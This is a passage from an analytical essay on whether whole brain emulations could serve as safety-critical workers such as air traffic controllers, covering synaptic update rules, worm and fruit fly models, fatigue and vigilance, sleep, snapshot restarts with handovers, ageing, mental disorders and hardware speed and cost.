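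A driver soon gets used to the brakes in a hired car. An emulation could adapt to a slightly inaccurate body in the same way, but only if it could learn.

### Update rules and frozen models

An emulation needs update rules as well as a scan, because even a perfect record of a brain at one instant would not show how the brain changes afterwards. These rules are harder to get right than anything in the scan. The brain changes over several timescales at once, and djbinder argues that scientists understand the slower changes less well than the fast ones. The last column of the table below is a rough guide, since most tasks draw on several of these processes.

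| Process | Timescale | What a controller might use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons respond to their inputs | Milliseconds | Reading the display, speaking, deciding |
| Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Following a sentence over the radio |
| Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | Minutes to hours | Remembering an instruction from earlier in the shift |
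| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks | Learning a new sector or procedure |

Most demonstrations so far calculate how neurons respond to their inputs but leave out slower processes, keeping the strength of every synapse fixed. With synapse strengths fixed, an emulation of a person might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, in djbinder's estimate, but it could not form new memories.

A frozen emulation of an excellent air traffic controller would retain the original's thirty years of experience, but no employer could use it because it would forget new information once its attention moved elsewhere. It could read the display, give a sensible instruction, and keep an aircraft's call sign in mind for as long as the relevant neurons stayed active. Ten minutes after promising another pilot a lower altitude, however, it would not know that it had done so.

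Rules for updating synapses are easy to add to the program, but the correct ones are hard to find because researchers would have to watch individual synapses change over hours or days inside an intact brain. Microscopes that can resolve synapses throughout a brain require dead tissue, so they capture each synapse only once. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but only under artificial conditions. Existing rules reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in particular ways, but nobody knows whether they also hold for normal brain activity.

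The necessary data would consist of many records, each giving a neuron's type, its starting state, the inputs it received and its measured state after a set time. The most direct way to collect them is from neurons grown in the laboratory. By djbinder's estimate, a million measurements would cost around $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The number needed is unknown. Whole-brain scans are much too coarse to replace such experiments, because many different rules at the synapse could produce the same average activity.

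Researchers have made progress on small circuits. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a study that combined a wiring diagram of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to model how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. The paper calls this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain. However, it covers only one specialised circuit, and a controller learning a new sector would use a large part of the brain.

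### The drug analogy

Builders are therefore likely to end up with rules that are roughly right. djbinder argues that the result would resemble the effects of taking a drug for a long time. The emulation would be coherent and recognisable, but it would learn and handle emotions differently and have a somewhat different personality.

The argument rests on how strongly small chemical changes affect living people. SSRI antidepressants alter how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety and insomnia, impair the formation of memories. Changing a single amino acid in the COMT enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. Lack of sleep disrupts the process that makes new memories last. If changes this small can alter learning and mood, a model that only approximates the chemistry could easily do the same.

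This is a good reason to expect some change, but djbinder doesn't say how large these effects would be, which is what matters for a safety-critical role. Many people do demanding jobs while taking an SSRI, but few passengers would want a controller taking a sedative that impairs memory. An emulation "on a drug" could fall anywhere between these cases.

Not all the examples concern update rules. Benzodiazepines cause drowsiness and slow people's reactions soon after a dose, well before any slow change in learning could show. The COMT research that Linssen and Koene cite concerns working memory, which operates over seconds. Both suggest that moment-to-moment thinking is also sensitive to chemistry, so a frozen emulation could suffer from the same kind of error.

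The analogy with a drug may understate the risk, because a steady dose tends to have a limited effect, whereas errors in an update rule can accumulate. Suppose a rule makes certain synapses 0.1 per cent too strong each day. Nobody would notice after a week, but after a year those synapses would be 44 per cent too strong if nothing corrected the drift. Living brains have mechanisms that keep their activity within a workable range, but an emulation would have them only if its builders included them and got them right. djbinder raises the possibility that wrong rules could push an emulation into states that no biological brain can enter, with unpredictable results.

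The main evidence on the other side is that people can lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak. djbinder concludes that the brain's moment-to-moment workings are fairly robust, and that errors in the update rules are the greater danger.

That evidence makes a complete breakdown less likely, but it is much weaker evidence of fitness for work. A patient who can hold a conversation may still be unable to keep ten aircraft apart. After an injury, the surviving tissue also still works by the right rules, and patients often recover partly because it reorganises itself. An error in the model of a common cell type would affect the whole emulated brain at once and leave no healthy part to compensate.

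### Whether some level of detail is enough

Every choice about what to leave out of an emulation depends on scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's name for the assumption that physics below some level of detail doesn't matter. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and viscosity, without tracking individual molecules, because those two quantities summarize what the molecules do. If scale separation holds for brains, similar quantities exist for neurons.

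A tiny change in the COMT gene affects how people think, but it may do so only because it alters how fast dopamine disappears. If so, a model of whole cells can include that speed as one number and leave out the molecule. Modellers can't keep adding such numbers indefinitely, though. Linssen and Koene suggest that each component of a model should have roughly 10 to 1,000 variables. A model of cells that needs far more than this is in effect a model of molecules.

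To test scale separation, researchers could build a series of models of one animal, each more detailed than the last, with every quantity measured in real animals. The assumption would gain support if the models' behaviour stopped improving beyond a certain level of detail, and would be in serious doubt if every extra layer, down to single molecules, kept changing the behaviour. A single failed model would prove little, because its builders might have chosen the right level of detail but the wrong numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues think the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is probably the only animal that anyone could now attempt to model at very high resolution.

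Work on this worm has shown that a wiring diagram alone is not enough. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in its head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different paths than the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Scale separation could still hold at a level that includes these chemicals. But the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed leave out neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

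For safety-critical work, an emulation also has to be detailed enough not to add rare failures. Suppose a simplified model makes the same decision as the original brain 9,999 times in 10,000, which would be an excellent result in neuroscience. If the original makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions, and the single disagreement is a new serious error, the emulation makes serious errors twice as often as the person.

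### Worms and flies

djbinder considers BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans*, the most advanced simulation of a whole organism. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes how it works. The nearby concentration of food drives the model's sensory neurons, the network drives 96 muscles in a simulated body, and the body's movement through a simulated fluid changes what the worm senses next.

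The Center describes a simulation of all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that 136 were modelled and list the complete network as future work. The model is still impressively detailed, with 14 types of ion channel and neurons divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long. But the team checked only five representative model neurons against electrical recordings and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.

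The team compared the model with living worms in two main ways. One comparison tested whether pairs of neurons became active together as often as in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the correlation for a typical pair was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team had adjusted the connections to reproduce the recorded activity, so this agreement was partly a fit rather than a prediction. The other comparison was of movement, and the model reproduced the worm's zigzag path towards food. Forward movement got worse when the researchers removed synapses or parts of neurons, which is decent evidence that the network helped produce it.

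BAAIWorm's synapses are frozen and it represents no particular worm. Real worms learn to associate smells with food or harm.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the researchers tested the model by feeding artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons and letting the activity spread. The resulting patterns resembled recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced brain activity behind feeding and grooming. The model had no body and did not learn.

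This model became the brain of Eon's virtual fly. On 8 March 2026, the company's chief executive announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) gave the fly "91% behavior accuracy". A controller who got 91 per cent of decisions right would get about one in 11 wrong. Two days later, Eon Systems published a technical account that did not repeat the figure and reported no measurements of the virtual fly against living ones.

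In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, and eats. The brain model plays a fairly small part in this behavior. Dust activates sensory neurons on the antennae, activity spreads through the network, and the program reads the result from a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body. Separate software, already trained to imitate walking flies, then moves the legs. The video shows activity in the visual system, but that activity has little influence on what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

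*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that a short list of rules could replace the brain. The fly would groom if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, so it cannot show whether the brain model works. The same problem could arise with an emulated pilot whose virtual body came with its own flying skills, since an examiner might be testing only the body software and learn nothing about the mind.

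Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. Her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate between them, and the fly walked. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga thinks that a random network might do as well in Eon's fly. Brunton's method differed somewhat from that of Eon, which says its engineers chose the links between brain and body by hand. But her result shows that realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain.

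Eon's own people have conceded much of this. Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, would seek stronger evidence by checking whether the model's circuits produce the rhythms that biologists find in real flies.

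Researchers have had a better map to work from since September 2026, when a large consortium published the wiring of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour and covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, connected to the brain through an intact neck. Eon's fly had no model of the nerve cord, so its body software had to supply the walking. Modellers could use the new map to find out how much of the walking comes from the nervous system itself, but the map is not a running model, so it cannot learn and has no behaviour to compare with a fly's.

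### Mice and human-sized simulations

Researchers have modelled parts of the mouse brain. One example, given by the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, is a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about one in 300 of those in the whole brain. A modelled piece of cortex has no body and performs none of a mouse's tasks, so nobody can check whether it behaves or learns as a mouse does. Researchers have compared a detailed model of the visual cortex with a simplified one on tests of visual acuity, which shows how much performance is lost through simplification but not how well either model matches the animal.

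The number of neurons simulated is, alone, a poor measure of progress. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, for about five minutes of simulated time. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was too coarse to show individual neurons, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Five minutes is too short to test the learning a worker does over a shift. Because the synapses were guesses, the model could not have contained the researcher's memories or skills, however long it ran.

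## Fatigue, learning and ageing in an emulated worker

A scan records a brain at one moment, but an employer needs a worker who is as good at the end of a shift as at the start, and still good after a year or thirty years. Human abilities change over all three periods. An emulation might avoid some of these changes. Its owner could also restart it from a stored state, or snapshot, whenever its performance slips, which no employer of people can do.

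### A long day awake

Researchers have known for decades that tired people do worse on tests, but it was hard to say whether the difference was large enough to be dangerous. In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) compared the effects of fatigue with those of alcohol, because the law already sets an alcohol limit for drivers. After about 18 hours awake, people did as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did with 0.05 per cent alcohol in their blood, the limit in Australia.

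One test measures little of what a job requires, so Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000), in *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, repeated the comparison with eight tests. They kept 39 people, 20 of them long-haul truck drivers, awake for 28 hours. On another day they gave the same people measured drinks until their blood alcohol reached about 0.1 per cent. On most of the tests, 17 to 19 hours awake impaired performance as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent. The volunteers had got up at about 5.45 in the morning, so they reached this point between 10.30 in the evening and just after midnight.

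Sleep loss markedly impaired performance on tests of passive watching but had no effect on visual search or logical reasoning, although alcohol made people much less accurate at both. A tired air traffic controller might still be able to work out how to separate two aircraft, but be slow to notice that they were converging. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults*, a review of sleep research, describes a similar pattern, in which sleep loss harms performance more on duller tasks and tired people fall back on habit.

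Tired people also judge their own condition badly. *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* reports a simulator experiment in which lack of sleep slowed drivers' reactions by an average of 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for alcohol. Coffee made the sleepy drivers feel less impaired while their driving got worse. If builders removed the feeling of tiredness from an emulation but not its cause, a supervisor could not rely on the emulation's confident answer about whether it was fit to carry on.

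### Long watches

Performance also begins to decline within half an hour of starting a watch, even in people who have slept well. In 1943 the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why air force radar operators were missing German submarines. He had volunteers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its rare jumps of two steps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

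Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research since then and find that psychologists still disagree about what goes wrong. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may become more reluctant to report one.

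An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose each pair of aircraft gives a controller an impression of danger, which averages 0 for safe pairs and 3 for converging pairs, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If she acts on every impression above 1.5, she catches 93 per cent of the converging pairs and raises a false alarm over 7 per cent of the safe ones. Later in the watch she catches only 69 per cent of the converging pairs. She may have raised her threshold to 2.5, which would also cut her false alarms to 0.6 per cent. Or her threshold may be unchanged but converging pairs now make a weaker impression, averaging 2, which would leave her false alarms at 7 per cent.

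In practice, the two are hard to separate, because an observer who stops looking at the screen for a while reports fewer signals and fewer false alarms. But all three explanations concern how a brain attends and decides, so a faithful emulation would probably show the same decline and might need the same breaks, even on new hardware.

It is less clear how much this matters at work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four conducted in real jobs. In one, radar operators' performance declined after 30 minutes if they were searching for submarines and after 45 minutes if they were searching for aircraft. Another, which mixed simulated data into live air traffic, found no decline among 16 operators. The night operator of a stable reactor has more in common with someone watching a clock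 hand than a busy air traffic controller does, because the controller is constantly talking to pilots. But controllers have quiet periods too, and *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* warns that their performance can degrade without them or their supervisors noticing.

### Older controllers

American air traffic controllers have to retire at 56. The Center for Retirement Research's *Inside the Minds of Older Workers* defends the logic of this rule with a 2009 study in which controllers and non-controllers had to reroute two aircraft on a collision course in a simulation game. Young controllers took 6 seconds and the oldest controllers took 10. Young non-controllers also took 10 seconds, and older ones took 20. The Center concludes that years of experience could not make up for slower thinking.

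In the same figures, older non-controllers were ten seconds slower than younger ones, but older controllers were only four seconds slower, so experience seems to have protected the controllers from much of the decline. Four seconds could matter in a real conflict, but solution time does not measure how often people make errors. An older controller who spots conflicts a minute earlier, because she knows where they tend to develop, could safely take longer to resolve them.

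*Understanding the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Age* reports that people's reactions and working memory begin to decline in their 30s or 40s, while their accumulated knowledge usually holds up into their 70s or 80s. An emulation that kept a 30-year-old's speed and went on adding knowledge for decades might therefore become a better controller than any person. Whether this is possible depends on why people slow down.

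### What an emulation would keep

| Cause of decline | Would an emulation have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Infections, pain, a heart attack on duty | No | It has no living body |
| Ageing and death of brain cells | No, unless builders add it | The program's parts do not wear out |
| Slower reactions at night | Yes, but adjustable | The main body clock is in the brain |
| Falling attention on a long watch | Probably | It seems to come from how brains attend and decide |
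| Need for sleep | Disputed | It depends on what sleep is for |
| Loss of flexibility with experience | Disputed | It depends on whether learning itself uses up flexibility |

An emulated worker would have the advantages listed at the top of the table. A person can fall ill during a shift, and Williamson and colleagues saw responses slow on several tests in the early hours and again in the early afternoon. An employer could give an emulated night controller a virtual world in which the sun rises at ten in the evening, so that it worked every night shift in its own daytime. Human night workers cannot fully adapt in this way because daylight and the people around them keep resetting their body clocks.

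### Sleep and synapses

An emulated worker might still need sleep, because sleep loss changes how the brain works as well as tiring the body. *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss* cites evidence that sleep loss disrupts communication between the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, two regions involved in sustained attention.

One influential explanation of why brains need sleep is the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis of the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli. They propose that a waking brain strengthens more synapses than it weakens because it is always learning. Stronger synapses use more energy and make neurons respond to more of their inputs, so important signals stand out less. A synapse near its maximum strength also can't strengthen much further to record anything new. During sleep, when the senses are largely shut off, the brain weakens most of its synapses.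 It weakens them roughly in proportion, which preserves their relative strengths and therefore the memories they store.

Tononi and Cirelli's group found some support in mice for the hypothesis that sleep generally weakens synapses. The synapses' contact areas were about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after a period awake. The hypothesis is still contested, partly because other experiments have found that sleep helps some new synapses to form. Weakening synapses is unlikely to be the only purpose of sleep.

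If the hypothesis is broadly right, an emulation that learned all day and never slept would deteriorate. Suppose its synapses grew 1 per cent stronger in every hour awake. After a 16-hour day they would be 17 per cent stronger, which a night's sleep could reverse. After a week without sleep they would be more than five times as strong, if nothing limited the growth. The extra energy that stronger synapses use in a brain wouldn't matter to an emulation, but it would still have trouble picking out signals and storing new memories.

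An emulation's builders could let it sleep, or they could write a program that replaced sleep by weakening the synapses directly. The program would need the right rule for how much to weaken each synapse, which is another of the slow update rules that nobody yet knows. If the builders froze the synapses instead, the synapses would build up no excess strength and, on this account, the emulation would not need sleep. But it would also form no new memories, so an emulation that can remember its shift may have to sleep for the same reason a person does.

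Other explanations of sleep are more favourable to emulations. Sleep may help to clear waste products from the brain, and a program produces none. The feeling of sleepiness comes partly from adenosine, a chemical that builds up during waking and whose effects caffeine blocks. These accounts are compatible with Tononi and Cirelli's, so builders who left out adenosine but kept learning could produce a worker that felt fresh at all hours while getting steadily worse at its job.

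### Restarting a rested copy

The economist Robin Hanson offers a way around the problem in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future economy where emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Many are "spurs", copies that split off to do a task of a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson expects ems to see a spur's end as a choice about whether to remember an afternoon, not as a death.

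Human fatigue is the reason for the short working lives. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's figures that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute during work and recovers by about 1 per cent a minute during rest. An hour's work would then lower performance by 6 per cent, and six minutes' rest would restore it. Hanson infers that employers would design many tasks to take about an hour. In the review's own example, a hospital lets an emulated surgeon have one good night's sleep and stores a snapshot. It starts a copy from the snapshot, lets the copy operate until it tires, deletes it after it has finished the operation in hand, and starts another. This gives every patient a surgeon who has slept well, without any further need for sleep.

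The example works because each operation is a separate job. Even then, a patient operated on in the morning may start bleeding in the afternoon, and the copy working then will never have met her.

An air traffic controller's work is much harder to divide into separate tasks. Suppose the snapshot dates from six in the morning and the supervisor restarts the emulated controller at two in the afternoon. The new copy is rested and skilled but knows nothing that has happened since six. The radar display shows it where the aircraft are, but not that one pilot has been mishearing instructions, that the controller has promised another a lower altitude after the next waypoint, or that a third turned down a route because of a storm. Every restart therefore requires a handover, in which the outgoing copy explains all this before the supervisor deletes it.

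People make mistakes at handovers too. In 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting explosions and fire killed 167 people. Such failures are hard to prevent because the incoming worker doesn't know what to ask.

Frequent restarts could therefore do more harm than the fatigue they remove. Suppose a fresh controller makes one serious error per 10,000 hours, and this rate rises by half an error per 10,000 hours with each hour since the last rest. Suppose also that one handover in 2,500 omits something that leads to a serious error. For an eight-hour shift, these invented figures give the following results.

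| Restarts during the shift | Errors while working, per 10,000 shifts | Errors from handovers, per 10,000 shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| One, after four hours | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Every two hours | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Every hour | 10 | 28 | 38 |

One restart helps a little, but restarting every hour, as Hanson's figures would suggest, makes the shift considerably more dangerous. This result depends on how often handovers cause serious errors. If only one in 25,000 did, hourly restarts would bring the total down to about 13. An employer would therefore have to measure how much errors increase with fatigue and how often handovers cause them before choosing how often to restart.

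The decline in attention on long watches makes the choice worse. If it starts within 30 minutes, restarting after four hours is much too late to prevent it, and restarting every half hour would mean 15 handovers in a shift. A short break would usually be a better remedy, because a controller who comes back after ten minutes remembers the traffic she left.

Overlapping shifts at a handover would be easier with emulations than with people. The employer could start the fresh copy 20 minutes early to watch the traffic alongside the tired one, and would pay only for the extra computing. With human controllers, the employer has to find two people and pay them both. The copies would also understand each other unusually well, but if one thinks something is too obvious to mention, the other may not think to ask about it.

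### A worker that never learns

If an employer deletes a copy each evening and starts a new one from the same snapshot the next morning, whatever the copy learned that day is lost. Suppose an air traffic controller confuses two similar call signs and nearly causes a collision. A person would be wary of similar call signs for years, but the next morning's copy would be just as likely to make the mistake again. After thirty years of daily restarts, about 11,000 copies would have done the job, none with more than a day's experience since the snapshot.

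Adding a warning about call signs to the morning briefing would help, but the briefing would get longer every year, and reading about a near miss teaches much less than having had one. Much of what people learn at work is also hard to write down, such as how a particular pilot sounds when he hasn't really understood.

The snapshot would also go out of date. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire points out in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015) that old programs tend to fail because the systems around them have changed and nobody has updated them. An emulated controller restored from a five-year-old snapshot would be as sharp as ever but would send aircraft along routes that no longer existed.

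A compromise is to let one emulation live continuously, with sleep, training and some real work, and to take a new snapshot of it every month. Hanson similarly suggests training one emulation to do a task and then splitting it into many copies that carry it out. The employer could also choose which experiences to keep, for example by taking the next snapshot from a copy that had a near miss. But each new snapshot would be a slightly different worker, so the old one's test results would no longer fully apply. The emulation that lived continuously would also age, in whatever sense an emulation can.

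### Whether experience itself ages a mind

Hanson thinks that emulated minds would age. In the summary in *The Age of Em*, he puts the subjective age of most working emulations, meaning the time they have experienced, at between 50 years and a few centuries. He expects older minds to grow less flexible and have to end or retire to a slower speed. In an interview with The Jim Rutt Show, he said that after roughly a subjective century, emulations' minds would be too fragile to compete with younger workers.

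In *More than death, fear decay*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues by analogy between minds and other complex systems that adapt. Programmers patch large software systems to meet new demands, and each patch makes the next one harder, until it's cheaper to start again. Companies and legal systems seem to become less flexible in a similar way. As people age, they rely less on quick, flexible thinking and more on stored knowledge. If adaptation itself causes this change, running an emulated mind on perfect hardware would not prevent it.

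Readers of the blog have raised good objections. In the thread *Can you think of exceptions?*, one commenter notes that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, although their tasks never change, so the simplest explanation for mental decline is that brain cells age like all the others. The commenter also points out that artificial neural networks often learn a new task faster because of what they already know. The reply is that nobody has shown that ageing cells cause all mental decline, and that neural networks have not yet been applied to systems as complex as the ones that rot. Another reader objects that software rots because people find it ever harder to understand and modify, whereas a brain can learn without anyone understanding it.

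Evidence from living people cannot separate the effects of accumulated experience from those of biological ageing, because everyone with 60 years of experience also has a brain at least that old. The controller study doesn't separate them either, because its older non-controllers had spent as many years learning as its older controllers, though about different things. An emulation would be the first mind in which experience could accumulate without biological ageing, so the first reliable evidence would come from running one for a very long time.

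The commenters seem to be right about normal careers, since cell ageing is well documented and mind rot is an analogy. A thirty-year career would also end long before Hanson's limit. But Hanson's limit concerns competitiveness, and the limit for a safety-critical role could be lower. An old emulation might handle familiar traffic very well but be slow to accept that a new kind of alarm is genuine. Its average performance would stay high while its worst errors became more likely, so an employer who waited for the average to fall would retire it too late.

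### Drift and new disorders

An emulation could also drift because its model is slightly wrong, for example if an update rule strengthens certain synapses by 0.1 per cent too much each day. Restoring the emulation from the same snapshot every month would limit that error to about 3 per cent, but it would also erase what the emulation had learned that month.

Supervisors could also check for drift by starting a copy from last year's snapshot, giving it and the current emulation the same simulated traffic, and comparing their responses. Nobody can compare a human controller with herself a year ago this directly. Some differences would come from useful learning, though, and telling these apart from damage would take expert judgement.

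Mental illness is harder to plan for. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue that a faithful emulation must inherit the human tendency to mental illness. They reason that mental functions are brain functions and human brains are prone to mental disorders, so an emulation that reproduces the brain's functions is prone to them too. They add that flaws in the emulation's construction could also cause disorders, which even perfectly reliable hardware would not prevent.

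The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how often disorders would occur. Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite a figure of 5.6 per cent for serious mental illness among American adults in 2020. The rate among emulations could be much lower, because employers would choose stable originals and could protect the copies from illness, poverty and drink. But a poor model could make it much higher. Linssen and Koene suggest that cheap emulations might be predisposed to mental disorders, or might develop kinds "not found in nature", and that running for a long time at low fidelity could damage a mind.

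No one has observed a mental disorder that only emulations get, so this is speculation, but the safeguards do have a gap here. Colleagues and doctors recognise depression or psychosis in a controller because they have seen it before. They might not recognise a disorder unique to emulations, especially if it didn't affect conversation but changed, say, how long the emulation kept relying on a faulty instrument.

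An emulation's surroundings could also make ordinary human disorders more likely. Hanson imagines virtual worlds of spectacular quality, but an employer trying to save money might provide only a desk, a radar display and a blank wall. Marloth, Deane-Drummond and colleagues, in *Anticipation and prevention of real risks of virtual environments in psychiatry*, warn that psychiatric patients appear to be particularly vulnerable in virtual settings, and discuss the risks of virtual bodies and virtual company. Unlike those patients, a continuously running emulation could not leave, and its only company might be its colleagues and other copies of itself.

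Restarting the copy from its snapshot every day would spare it the years of isolation but create a different strain. Each morning it would wake expecting the date of the snapshot and learn, just before its shift, that nine years had passed, for example, and that its original's mother had died. The employer could hide the news, but a controller who is wrong about the year may be wrong about other things that matter. Linssen and Koene expect the move out of a biological body to change people's personality, needs and goals in any case. They suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, before the emulation has had time to react to its new situation. Early tests would be a sensible check of the scan, but they would miss the later changes that an employer has to worry about.

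Hanson's remedy for ems who become depressed or lovesick is to replace them with versions saved before the trouble began. This should work if the cause was something that happened to the emulation, such as a bereavement or a frightening near miss. If the cause is a fault in the model, the restored version has the same fault and will probably break down again after about the same time. The employer could learn that time from the first few failures and restart the emulation well before it, provided that the failures were noticeable and none happened while the emulation was controlling aircraft.

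## Speed, hardware faults and attacks

A mentally healthy emulated air traffic controller could still stop working mid-shift if its computer failed. The hardware also limits how fast an emulation can think, and an attacker who broke into the computer could steal or alter the emulation.

### How many computers, and how fast

By a 2026 estimate, running one emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class GPUs, the processors companies use to train AI models. At the central figure of 20,000 GPUs and a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it would need a cluster close in size to xAI's giant Colossus, and that memory and the links between chips would be the bottlenecks.

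Memory accounts for most of the 20,000. The program has to store the strength and recent history of 170 trillion synapses. At about 20 bytes each, this takes about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The lower estimates assume that builders delete the weakest synapses to save space, but nobody has tested how that would affect a mind.

The arithmetic is lighter, because most neurons fire only a few times a second and the program can ignore a synapse until a signal reaches it. At human speed the processors would often be idle, so the emulation could think somewhat faster on the same machines for the same money. It could not go much faster, because the program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next. Each GPU needs about 11 microseconds to update its 4.3 million neurons. At five times human speed,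 a step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds to exchange signals with the other GPUs. At ten times human speed, a step must finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

A fivefold speedup may be optimistic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large language model, reports that messages between distant GPUs take up to tens of microseconds. But signals between distant parts of a real brain take milliseconds, so engineers might not need every message to arrive within one simulation step. Fudan University's simulation of 86 billion neurons ran far slower, taking about two minutes to compute each second of activity.

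Hanson expects emulations to run much faster, and in his interview with The Jim Rutt Show he put the typical one at about 1,000 times human speed. He assumes that adding processors will keep increasing speed, because the brain works in parallel and nerve signals are far slower than electronic ones. In *The Age of Em*, he expects cost to rise in proportion to speed up to at least a million times human speed. He chose 1,000 for economic reasons, since he expects the emulations' economy to double every month, and at 1,000 times human speed an emulation would live through about a century, its whole useful life, in that month.

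At 1,000 times human speed, each step would last a ten-millionth of a second, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. Hanson's emulations would therefore need compact, purpose-built machines, whereas the 2026 estimate is for chips that anyone can rent now. An employer of the first emulations should plan on the lower figure.

### Whether faster thinking means fewer errors

SPAR-H, a simplified relative of THERP that NRC analysts use, gives a rough idea of how much the chance of error falls when people have extra time. It starts from an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, then, like HEART, multiplies it by a factor for each relevant condition, including the time available. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) trace the time multipliers for diagnosis to a THERP table of how control room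 staff perform within various periods.

| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Error probability | Matching period in THERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | None | 1 | 1 minute |
| Barely adequate | 10 | 0.1 | 20 minutes |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 | 30 minutes |
| Extra | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 hour |
| Expansive | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 day |

Suppose a fault leaves 40 minutes for a diagnosis that takes a person 35. The person's 5-minute margin counts as nominal time, so the estimated probability of error is 0.01. An emulation thinking five times as fast would need 7 minutes. Its 33-minute margin is longer than the time it needs, so it counts as expansive time and the estimate falls to 0.0001.

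That calculation counts all 35 minutes as thinking time. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include the time it takes to read instruments, gather information, get permission and talk to colleagues. If these take 20 of the 35 minutes, the emulation can shorten only the other 15 and needs 23 minutes in all. It then has "extra time" rather than "expansive time", and the estimate is 0.001.

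SPAR-H also gives no credit for extra diagnosis time unless more than 30 minutes are available. For people, clock time and thinking time are the same, so there was no need to specify which one the 30 minutes refers to. An emulated air traffic controller running at five times human speed, with two minutes to separate two aircraft, would have ten minutes of thinking time but would get no credit by either measure.

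More basically, thinking faster may not help in the way that extra clock time does. A crew with a whole day to find a fault can bring in a fresh shift, phone the manufacturer and collect more readings from the plant. In the Halden simulator, a faster mind would have had to wait just as long for the flat lines that helped to expose the false gauges, and would have spent five times as much thought on the misleading readings. Speed should help most when the worker already has the information and lacks only the time to think it through, as when choosing how to separate two aircraft.

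Running an emulation faster would also make its shift feel longer. Eight hours at five times human speed would feel like 40 hours, and a decline in attention that normally starts after half an hour would start after six minutes of clock time. An employer would do better to run the emulation at human speed and speed it up only in an emergency.

### Machines that stop

A crash stops a machine. A bit flip changes one stored digit from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, and large computers detect and correct most of these. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result and the machine detects no error.

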